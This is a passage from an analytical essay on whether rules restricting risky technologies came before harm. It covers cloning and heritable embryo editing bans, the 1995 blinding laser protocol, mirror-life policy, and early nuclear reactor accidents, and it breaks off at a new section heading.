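WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their policies. The next assessment's full report, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, is due at the end of 2026. In November 2026 NOAA still expected a recovery later this century.

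The ozone layer may recover later than projected because the treaty exempts feedstocks, ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Communications* that found that about 3.6 per cent leaks and that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If this continues, it could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years.

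## Have bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing held?

Many governments banned human cloning and heritable genome editing before anyone had done either, whereas the ozone treaty limited products that people had used for decades. *Reproductive cloning* means producing a child with the same nuclear genes as another person, living or dead. *Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and starting a pregnancy with it, so that the child can pass the change to descendants. Doctors already treat some genetic diseases by editing cells in a patient's blood or liver, but the patient's children do not inherit those changes.

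Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned human birth. The rules against heritable editing failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited.

### The rush to ban cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's udder cell. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with the udder cell, and put the resulting embryo into another ewe. They made 277 fused eggs to get one lamb.

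Eleven months later, nineteen European countries signed what Laurance, health editor of The Independent, called the first binding international ban on human cloning. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another. States cannot make exceptions even for public safety or health, as they can with other parts of the parent convention. The protocol came into force in March 2001. Britain did not sign, because it had not joined the convention.

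Britain relied instead on a control point, the licence that clinics needed to work with human embryos. The government assumed that the licensing authority could stop cloning by refusing a licence. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 law on embryos did not cover those made by Dolly's method, so the authority had no power over them. According to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), ministers introduced a bill six days later, and it became law on 4 December. The Act made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Parliament could act this quickly partly because the Act did not restrict research on cloned embryos.

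The United States Congress could not separate the debate over reproductive cloning from the one over cloning for research. Scientists hoped to clone embryos, extract their stem cells and destroy what was left, which some legislators thought as wrong as making a cloned baby. In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning but split ten to seven in favour of a four-year moratorium on research cloning (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Supporters of a total ban argued that any cloning research would eventually lead to a cloned baby, and opponents refused to give up the research. Congress never passed a total ban or a ban on reproductive cloning alone.

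The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly filled the gap. In a 1998 letter, it told research institutions that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* notes that the letter led to no follow-up action. A companion article, *State Laws on Human Cloning*, counts seventeen states that ban cloning to produce children.

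UN members had the same argument. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but other countries wanted it to ban cloning for research too. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005).

### Whether law or biology has prevented cloned births

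Some people wanted to clone humans. Representatives of three groups that planned to do so spoke at a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002). The groups had private money and would probably have worked outside the United States. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company with ties to a UFO religion, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, but it never proved that she existed.

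Reproductive cloning was still legal in many countries. About sixty had banned it by 2013, according to an advocate Rovner interviewed for NPR, the American public radio network, so well over a hundred had not. If cloning had been as easy as ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), one of these groups would probably have managed it somewhere.

A healthy birth is now a bigger obstacle to human cloning than making the embryo. In 2013 scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos that grew well enough to yield stem cells. In January 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first two monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, but they had used dozens of surrogate mothers. Anyone trying this with humans at a similar success rate would need dozens of women willing to risk failed pregnancies, and some of the babies might die.

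The law has probably helped to keep human cloning difficult, because the scientists most able to improve the odds of success work in universities and licensed clinics, where they would lose their careers for trying. But the bans have never had to stop someone who was both determined and capable, so they deserve less credit than the clean record suggests.

### The older rules against editing

The cloning protocol's parent treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, already restricted heritable editing. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. A cancer treatment that happens to damage a patient's sperm is therefore allowed, because the damage is not its aim. The convention binds only the countries that have ratified it, and each must enforce it through its own laws.

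Article 13 came fifteen years before scientists developed CRISPR, the tool that made editing easy. CRISPR guides an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, though not always as the scientist intends. Britain did not join the convention but reached a similar result in 2008, when Parliament replaced the cloning Act with a broader rule. Clinics may now implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, with a possible exception for preventing serious mitochondrial disease.

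The American ban on heritable genome editing is a clause of about a hundred words that Congress has attached to the federal budget every year since 2015. Anyone who wants to test a new medical product on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial can normally begin if the agency does not object within thirty days. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo, and it treats any such application as never received, so the thirty days never start. Congress can end the ban by leaving the clause out one year. Private laboratories can still edit embryos that they do not intend to implant.

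Patent holders can also restrict heritable editing through their licences. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit changing the human germline, the cells that pass DNA to the next generation. But universities and government agencies do not need a written licence for their own research, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains.

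### He Jiankui's experiment

He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people naturally lack a stretch of 32 DNA letters in both copies of this gene, which makes them resistant to most strains of the virus.

The data that He presented at a summit in Hong Kong in November 2018 showed that he had not reproduced this natural change. One twin had new alterations in both copies of the gene, and nobody had studied their effects. The other kept one working copy and so probably gained little or no resistance. The embryos also showed signs of being *mosaics*, with different cells carrying different edits, and He had found a possible edit in the wrong part of one embryo's genome. He implanted the embryos anyway. The fathers' HIV was a weak reason to take any of these risks,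 because clinics can already wash the virus out of sperm.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 banned clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but they carried no criminal penalty. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, says China's laws on the subject were ill defined at the time. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for "illegal medical practice", a broad offence not written specifically for gene editing. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval and practised medicine without the proper qualifications.

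China then tightened its rules, as NPR (2023) reports. Since March 2021 it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The law was a reaction to He Jiankui's embryo editing, but it came before any known case of human reproductive cloning.

He Jiankui told The New York Times in January 2026 that his experiment had produced three "healthy, beautiful babies", the twins and a third child born later. No independent doctor has evaluated them, according to Zimmer (2026), so it is not known whether this first breach of the rule caused any harm.

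He Jiankui's imprisonment seems to have frightened other scientists. A columnist whose article the Center for Genetics and Society republished has heard from researchers who privately favour editing embryos, though most are still too timid to say so in public. But He himself has since vowed to resume work on edited babies, according to *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (Stein, 2025).

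### Attempts to reopen the question

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (an industry body) and two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated in an editorial that the research needed to understand the risks would "take much more than a decade", so by that estimate the moratorium would expire before the research was finished.

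Within months several American companies were planning to do that research themselves. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur once briefly married to He, told NPR (2025) that her company, Manhattan Genomics, would be the one to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". It lobbied to revise the budget clause, then closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie immediately launched another company, Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States and to follow US law. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin wanted to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks.

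Other companies have considered working abroad. Preventive, whose investors include the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. A founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of Nucleostream suggested going overseas to implant edited embryos. He thought that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in one to two years.

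In June 2026 the science became more favourable to them. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University had shown in 2020 how badly CRISPR could go wrong in embryos. The researchers fertilised healthy eggs with sperm from men who carried a mutation that causes blindness, and used CRISPR to cut the faulty gene. They hoped the embryos would repair it by copying the healthy version. In about half of the embryos the repair failed, and some lost the entire chromosome.

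For the new experiment, Egli's team used base editors, which nick one strand of the DNA and change a single letter instead of cutting both strands. They targeted two genes in fertilised eggs and two-cell embryos, one that affects cholesterol and one that controls the haemoglobin that a fetus makes. Zimmer reports that they changed both genes, sometimes in the same embryo, and found none of the extensive damage they had seen with CRISPR.

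But some cells kept the original DNA, so the embryos were mosaics. This is a serious problem for a clinic, because it can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and those might have the right edit while others do not. In 2020 the American and British scientific academies found it "difficult to envision" a test that could check every cell before implantation. Egli's group plans to look for ways to avoid mosaics and says the method is not ready for patients.

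The experiment was legal because nobody intended to start a pregnancy. But *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Alexis Komor, a genome-editing researcher, thought Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height and intelligence, is sponsoring the next stage. The federal government does not fund research on human embryos, so it cannot attach conditions to grants for this work the way it did for recombinant DNA.

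Some governments are also reconsidering. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected to the section. In October 2026 the council held the first meeting of a wider consultation on whether to allow heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The same month, two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

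### Why editing is harder to stop than cloning

Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. A fertility clinic that injects sperm into eggs can inject an editing tool at the same time, and the rest is ordinary IVF. In 2024 one of Preventive's founders estimated that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. He Jiankui showed that a small team could do it, though he did it badly, and doing it safely is harder.

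Far more laboratories could attempt heritable genome editing than human cloning. About 96,000 American births in 2023 came from IVF, so many clinics have most of the equipment and skills needed for editing. Cloning requires people who can replace an egg's nucleus without ruining the egg, and even the few groups that have cloned monkeys lose most of their embryos.

Few people want a clone, but many would like a child without an inherited disease. Most of them don't need genome editing, because a clinic can make several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. Screening cannot help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, but such couples are very rare. A 2019 analysis of nineteen single-gene disorders estimated that editing might benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year. Undark also cites estimates that it might help up to 200 couples in India with beta thalassaemia,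 a blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease.

The larger market would be for enhancement. Berry told the Berkeley conference that there was "not really any benefit" in using editing against disease, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Editing is unlikely to provide one soon, because intelligence depends on very large numbers of genes, and Egli thinks scientists could change perhaps three to five in one embryo before the risk of failure became too high. But customers may not wait for good evidence, since people already pay companies such as Nucleus for predictions of intelligence that geneticists consider inaccurate.

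### Safety and moral objections

The FDA objected to cloning because it was unsafe. In 2023 the organisers of an international summit on genome editing opposed allowing pregnancies with edited embryos, partly because evidence that editing was safe and effective was lacking. Safety objections attract wide support because people who disagree about the moral status of embryos can still agree not to risk injuring a child. But such an objection weakens with every successful experiment. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise the summit, says the technology is not safe enough yet but is "definitely getting there".

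According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan go further and argue that the traditional case for prohibition would be much weaker if scientists could reverse an edit. Reversal would help later generations, but it might come too late for a child whose body had developed with a faulty edit.

Safety may also be harder to establish than it looks. Ana Iltis, a bioethicist at Wake Forest University, warns that some harmful effects might appear only after birth. Researchers could find those only by creating edited children, and effects on their descendants would take decades to show. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, adds that editing an embryo in a dish, which it calls a "possible person", gives the parents a healthy child who is genetically theirs rather than rescuing an existing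 patient. That benefit justifies some risk, but less than saving a dying baby would. However, doctors could not prove that IVF was safe before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and about fifteen million have been born since.

Moral objections do not depend on laboratory results. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) bases the cloning ban mainly on human dignity, and argues that people have an interest in keeping "the essentially random nature" of their genes. That reasoning would rule out cloning even in a case where nobody was using the child as a means to an end. Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar, worries about pressure on parents, which better editing tools would make worse. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change their future child's skin colour.

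But moral views change too. In 2015 Britain used its exception for mitochondrial disease to let clinics create embryos with a donor's mitochondria, which girls born this way can pass on to their own children. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all twenty countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. Majorities in sixteen also thought gene-editing research was a misuse of technology. The answers evidently depend on the wording, but they suggest that moral opposition is much weaker when the purpose is medical.

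The cloning bans are more secure than the American ban on heritable genome editing, because cloning remains dangerous, few people want it, and the moral objection applies to nearly every use. If Congress dropped the budget clause, the FDA would have to consider applications for editing. The agency judges whether treatments are safe and effective, so it would have little basis for rejecting an application on the ground that changing future generations is wrong.

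## What do blinding lasers and mirror life show about acting before first use?

Governments can enforce bans on cloning and embryo editing by prosecuting scientists and clinics, but a ban on a weapon has to restrain governments themselves. In October 1995 governments outlawed lasers designed to blind people permanently, six weeks after the United States had ordered fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could do so. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules, is much further from being built than those lasers were. Nobody has made any, and since December 2024 many scientists have argued against making it.

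### How close the lasers were

The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so even a portable laser can permanently blind someone from a long way off. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet, quoted in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), advertised the device's power to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

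On 31 August the US Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty prototypes of a laser that fitted onto an M16 rifle. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the wider programme called for about 2,500 of the lasers. The Army described the laser as a weapon against optical equipment, but also said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet.

Human Rights Watch listed eight countries with reported research programmes on blinding lasers and believed that none had started full-scale production. The United States had spent more than $400 million on the weapons and had taken two types to the Gulf War without using them.

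However, someone may already have used lasers this way. In the early 1980s British warships carried a laser to dazzle people, and American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. It inferred this from reports of injuries and known purchases of lasers, so the date of the first harm is uncertain.

### How the Red Cross got a treaty

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare anti-personnel lasers illegal. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden then tried at the United Nations and failed again. A US legal memorandum, reproduced in a casebook by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cited these failures as evidence that other countries did not want a ban.

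The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied how laser weapons worked and what they did to the eye. They also compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed. (Human Rights Watch later replied that soldiers would probably shoot the people they had blinded.) At the last meeting, the participants disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

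Most governments remained indifferent. They had called a conference for the autumn of 1995 to strengthen the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get other weapons considered at all. The ICRC sent out a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995 twenty-five countries supported a ban, and only the United States opposed one. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the campaign for the ICRC, thinks the Chinese and American weapons helped the campaign, because they convinced doubtful officials that blinding lasers were real and would spread.

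The American position changed within months. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry. On 1 September, the day after the Army awarded its contract, Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind unaided eyes permanently and would support a treaty. Human Rights Watch suspected he had chosen this wording to protect every existing programme. But on 5 October, while diplomats were negotiating in Vienna, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop work on the rifle laser. The conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons eight days later.

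### What the protocol leaves open

The protocol bans states from using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone. When they use other military lasers, they must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people.

The ban protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. It does not cover blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military lasers, including those used against optical equipment. It is unclear how this applies to a laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars, which blinds the soldier without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that this blinding is deliberate, so the exception for side effects cannot excuse it. A government that wanted to use the weapon would probably read the text differently.

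States are also allowed to develop, make and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The delegates also dropped an Austrian proposal that states consult each other about compliance, because they lacked time.

### A model or a special case

The ban has held anyway. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) found that no state had ever used such a laser in armed conflict. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, therefore treat the protocol as a model.

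In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argued that stigma may have discouraged even countries outside the treaty from making blinding lasers. It also pointed out that the ban had not held back other lasers, such as those that guide bombs or correct eyesight. Armies also had a selfish reason to agree to the ban. Experts at the ICRC's meetings expected rich countries to have blinding lasers to themselves for at most twenty or thirty years, after which their own soldiers would face them.

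Crootof, a law professor, thinks the protocol succeeded because armies gave up so little. Drawing on her own historical study and a similar one by Sean Watts, she listed twelve circumstances that favour a weapons ban. They include a weapon that works poorly, another way to achieve the same military aim, and a ban with a clear and narrow scope. Blinding lasers fitted most of them, but she thinks autonomous weapons clearly fit only one, an active public campaign. According to The Science Diplomat, governments agreed to start drafting rules on those weapons only in November 2026.

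The American programme supports her explanation. The ICRC predicted that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than ordinary rifles, but the US Army expected to pay $85,000 to $100,000 for each of its own. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on these weapons and concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. Armies could also keep dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, although Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

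Human Rights Watch conceded in 2015 that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", and argued that the greater danger of autonomous weapons made banning them more urgent. That danger is a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make one more likely, because armies will be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform warfare.

An article in Just Security argues that international law should rely on general principles rather than ban particular technologies, because the facts behind a ban may change. If doctors learn to restore sight, for example, laser blindness will no longer be incurable. But a general rule against causing unnecessary suffering already existed, and American military lawyers had concluded that it allowed deliberate blinding.

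The protocol is also evidence that an early rule can work without a control point. Nobody inspects these armies or could withhold a licence or material they needed.

### Why biologists fear mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural life almost always uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, because all these molecules would have to flip at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

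Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise natural bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules. *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), a briefing by the World Health Organization (WHO), warns that mirror bacteria might evade both. They could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most existing antibiotics would not work against them. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but not for every species at risk.

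Individual mirror molecules are much less worrying because they cannot reproduce. They may make good medicines, since they seem to last longer in the body and, as BBC Science Focus reports, are less likely to provoke an immune response. The scientists fear that a whole mirror bacterium could avoid an immune response in the same way.

Biologists had discussed mirror life informally for decades before anyone studied the risk thoroughly. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, when a journalist asked the geneticist George Church about mirror germs in 2010, he first replied that they could not infect us. In December 2024 he was one of 38 scientists from nine countries who published a warning in *Science*. They wrote that, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than they feared, mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should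 not be created". Their recommendation was stricter than the one biologists agreed on in 1975, which let most recombinant DNA research continue under containment.

### Where research should stop

There is now wide agreement that mirror organisms themselves should not be created. An article in Think Global Health says its authors know of no scientist who still aims to create mirror life. NTI (2026), an American security organisation, and a Chinese arms control association said in a joint statement that such organisms "should never be created". Two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund the work, according to ECOticias.

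Scientists disagree about the steps that lead to a mirror cell, mainly about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicines, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line.

*How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (2025), in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a proposal by John Evans and four colleagues that falls between allowing the research and banning it. Researchers would stop at set decision points to assess the danger before going on. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in the same magazine, accepts that this would suit legitimate researchers but objects that it does too little about people who want to cause a catastrophe. The objection is serious because someone with bad intentions would not stop at a decision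 point and could use whatever careful researchers had published before reaching it.

### The sceptics' case

Hardly anyone publicly argues for making a mirror organism, so sceptics mostly question how great the danger is and whether a ban is needed yet.

Their best argument is that the hazard has only been inferred. Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium infect anything, and WHO says that mirror bacteria "might" evade immune systems. They might also starve, because most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list the counterargument that some bacteria can live on simple molecules with no handedness, and that mirror versions of those bacteria might be dangerous if they escaped.

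Recombinant DNA also looked dangerous in theory, and the tests on mice helped reassure biologists. Scientists can study how living things respond to mirror molecules, but a full test of mirror life would require building the organism, so if the warning is a false alarm, there may be no safe way to prove that.

Sceptics also worry that a ban would hinder useful research. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) explains that mirror cells appeal to some people as a way to make medicines, partly because natural viruses probably could not infect them. WHO thinks chemists could make enough mirror molecules without such cells. If so, research would lose little by giving up mirror cells, but it might lose a lot if a ban also covered mirror ribosomes.

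### Rules and timing in late 2026

No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The nearest thing to a binding rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House issued in July. It bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the policy could lose its current federal grants and be ineligible for new ones in the life sciences for up to five years. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write its terms into their grants and contracts.

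NIH used the same control point for recombinant DNA, and it had the same gap. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. The policy also generally leaves scientists free to design organisms on a computer.

There seems to be time to do more. In February 2026, WHO reported an estimate that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that a focused and well-funded effort might succeed sooner.

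### A live test of the conditions

Mirror life meets most of the enabling conditions. Respected scientists have given a vivid warning, no industry depends on the organism, apparently nobody is trying to make it, and chemical synthesis can replace it in its main use. Two conditions are missing, because the scientists who gave the warning do not trust containment and nobody can safely test the whole hazard. Grants give governments only partial control over the research.

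If the conditions matter as much as the older cases suggest, we should expect the few countries with capable laboratories to pass binding rules, covering private work too, well before anyone can build a mirror cell. It would be evidence against this idea if the capability arrived while those countries still had only funding policies and scientists' promises, and stronger evidence if a laboratory then made a mirror bacterium. One failure would not refute the idea, but it would matter because few technologies will ever meet so many of the conditions.

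A successful ban on mirror life would be weaker evidence. Some of the scientists calling for one were at the 2025 Asilomar meeting and know the history of recombinant DNA well, so the two cases are not independent. Almost nobody wants to make mirror life, so banning it, like banning cloning, is not much of a test. Restricting the mirror ribosome would be a harder test because researchers have good reasons to want one. If governments restrict it anyway, having little to give up matters less for early regulation than the older cases imply.

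## Did these rules really come before the harm?

Most of the celebrated rules came before a disaster, but fewer came before any harm at all. These are the four dates for each, with treaties dated by when governments adopted or signed them:

| Rule | First serious warning | First known harm | First rule | Hazard measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor rules | By 1947 | 1945, to weapons researchers | 1948 siting formula, 1954 licensing law | Partly, in 1979 | After some harm, before disaster |
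| British reactor licensing | By 1947 | 1945, in America | 1959 | 1957 | After damage was under way |
| Lunar quarantine | 1960 | None | 1967 | 1969–71 | Before any harm |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | 1973 | None known | 1974 moratorium, 1976 guidelines | 1977–79 | Before any harm |
| American ban on CFC spray cans | 1974 | Detected in 1985 | 1978 | 1985–88 | Before any detected harm |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | Detected in 1985 | 1987 | 1985–88 | After damage was under way |
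| European cloning ban | 1971 | None known | 1998 | Not yet, in humans | Before any harm |
| European limit on heritable editing | By 1975 | None confirmed | 1997 | Not yet | Before any harm |
| Blinding laser protocol | 1986 | Possibly the early 1980s | 1995 | 1989–91 | Probably after some harm, before disaster |

The rules that came before any harm mostly dealt with hazards that proved small or absent, or that hardly anyone has tested. The definition partly explains this. Real hazards often hurt somebody before a rule arrives, so counting only the rules that came before any harm favours false alarms. The main exception is the American spray can ban of 1978, which dealt with a real hazard seven years before anyone detected the damage.

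### Deaths and accidents before the reactor rules

People died of radiation before there were any reactor rules, but they were not working on a reactor. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was stacking bricks by hand around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the metal and brought it closer to a self-sustaining chain reaction. He dropped one, which briefly set off a runaway reaction, and he died within a month. In May 1946 his colleague Louis Slotin was lowering a reflector over the same ball when it slipped, and he died nine days later.

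Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a set of Los Alamos training notes, says that researchers did such experiments by hand because of wartime urgency and switched to remote control only after Slotin's accident. Urgency is a better excuse for the first death than for the second, which happened nine months after the war ended. Three earlier accidents had pointed to the need for better controls, so the rule at Los Alamos was plainly a reaction to accidents.

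Edward Teller's reactor committee worried about a radioactive cloud drifting from a reactor. That danger is different from an exposed chain reaction, which can kill people standing next to it. When the committee wrote its siting formula in 1948, nobody was known to have died from such a cloud.

The next important accident happened on 12 December 1952 at NRX, a Canadian research reactor. *The Chalk River Accident in 1952* (Cross, 1980) describes it as the first destructive accident in what was then a fairly large reactor of its type. The operators controlled NRX partly with twelve shut-off rods, which absorbed neutrons and stopped the chain reaction when they dropped into the core. *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952* (Lewis, 1953) gives the sequence of events.

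While the reactor was shut down, a man in the basement opened the wrong valves and lifted at least three rods. His supervisor went down and corrected the valves, but two or three rods stuck on the way back, just low enough to switch off the warning lights on the control desk. The supervisor then told his assistant by telephone to press buttons 4 and 1, when he meant 4 and 3. Button 1 raised four more rods, and the chain reaction began to grow rapidly. About twenty seconds later the assistant tried to drop them again, but only one fell, and it took about a minute and a half.

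An experiment had left some of the fuel with only weak, temporary cooling. The water around it boiled, which pushed the power higher, and some of the uranium melted. The staff finally stopped the reaction by draining the heavy water, which the reactor needed to keep going. By then a million gallons of cooling water were carrying about 20,000 curies of fission products into the basement. Nobody died, but the accident wrecked the core.

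Chalk River's engineers had made only minor changes to the reactor's safety system since 1947, but they revised it after the accident. Lewis recommended raising the first group of rods soon after a shutdown, so that they would be ready to drop if something went wrong. He was wary of simply adding equipment. By one description, the reactor already had 900 devices for shutting it down and only one for starting it up, and he thought a few more safety devices might complicate the operators' work enough to cause a different kind of accident.

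Windscale, in north-west England, was much worse for the public. In October 1957, workers were trying to release energy that had built up in the graphite of a reactor that made plutonium for bombs. The reactor overheated and caught fire. According to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*, this was the first reactor accident to release a substantial amount of radiation beyond the plant. Radioactive iodine got into local milk, which the authorities confiscated. The encyclopedia article *Windscale fire* gives an estimate of about 100 eventual cancer deaths but adds that studies of actual cancer cases suggest fewer.

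The fire meets the definition of a disaster because it forced a political response by itself. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority announced an inquiry within five days, according to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October*. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* reports that the fire also led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, both in 1959. But the Act exempted the Authority's own sites, so at first the new inspectors had no power over Windscale.

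The fire cannot explain the American licensing system, because the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had licensed its first private reactor two months earlier. But *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) lists the fire among the inspirations for the risk studies of the 1970s. The best known of these studies found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the total risk than the huge accidents that licensing had focused on.

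On 3 January 1961 three men died at SL-1, a small Army reactor at the Idaho test station. Investigators concluded that one of them had pulled out the central control rod by hand while trying to reconnect it. The rod had a history of sticking, according to Idaho National Laboratory's account of the site.

Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) describes what changed. The AEC questioned the owners of all forty-seven licensed reactors about their shutdown procedures and control equipment, and modified some of the licences. One of its commissioners told Congress that in future, moving a single rod would not be able to start a chain reaction in any reactor. A supervisor recalled "a totally new way of doing business with reactors". At the Idaho station, two-page procedures grew into thick books. Some reactors stood idle for two years while committees reviewed them.

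The Army carried on with its small reactors, and the accident had little immediate effect on public opinion. The union fighting the Fermi reactor near Detroit cited SL-1 as proof that reactors did not belong near cities, but it lost. Others had replied that most of the radioactivity stayed inside SL-1's building, even though it was not designed as a containment building. The investigators also found that the AEC had never clearly assigned responsibility for continuing to inspect SL-1. The AEC seems to have examined companies' plans more carefully than it watched its own reactor.

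The American rules came after some harm. Two researchers had died before Teller's committee first met, and the NRX accident came before the licensing law of 1954. But no American reactor had injured a member of the public, so it is fair to call the rules early in the weaker sense. The British law was a reaction, so a history that covers only the American rules makes nuclear regulation look more farsighted than it was.

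### Infections before the DNA guidelines

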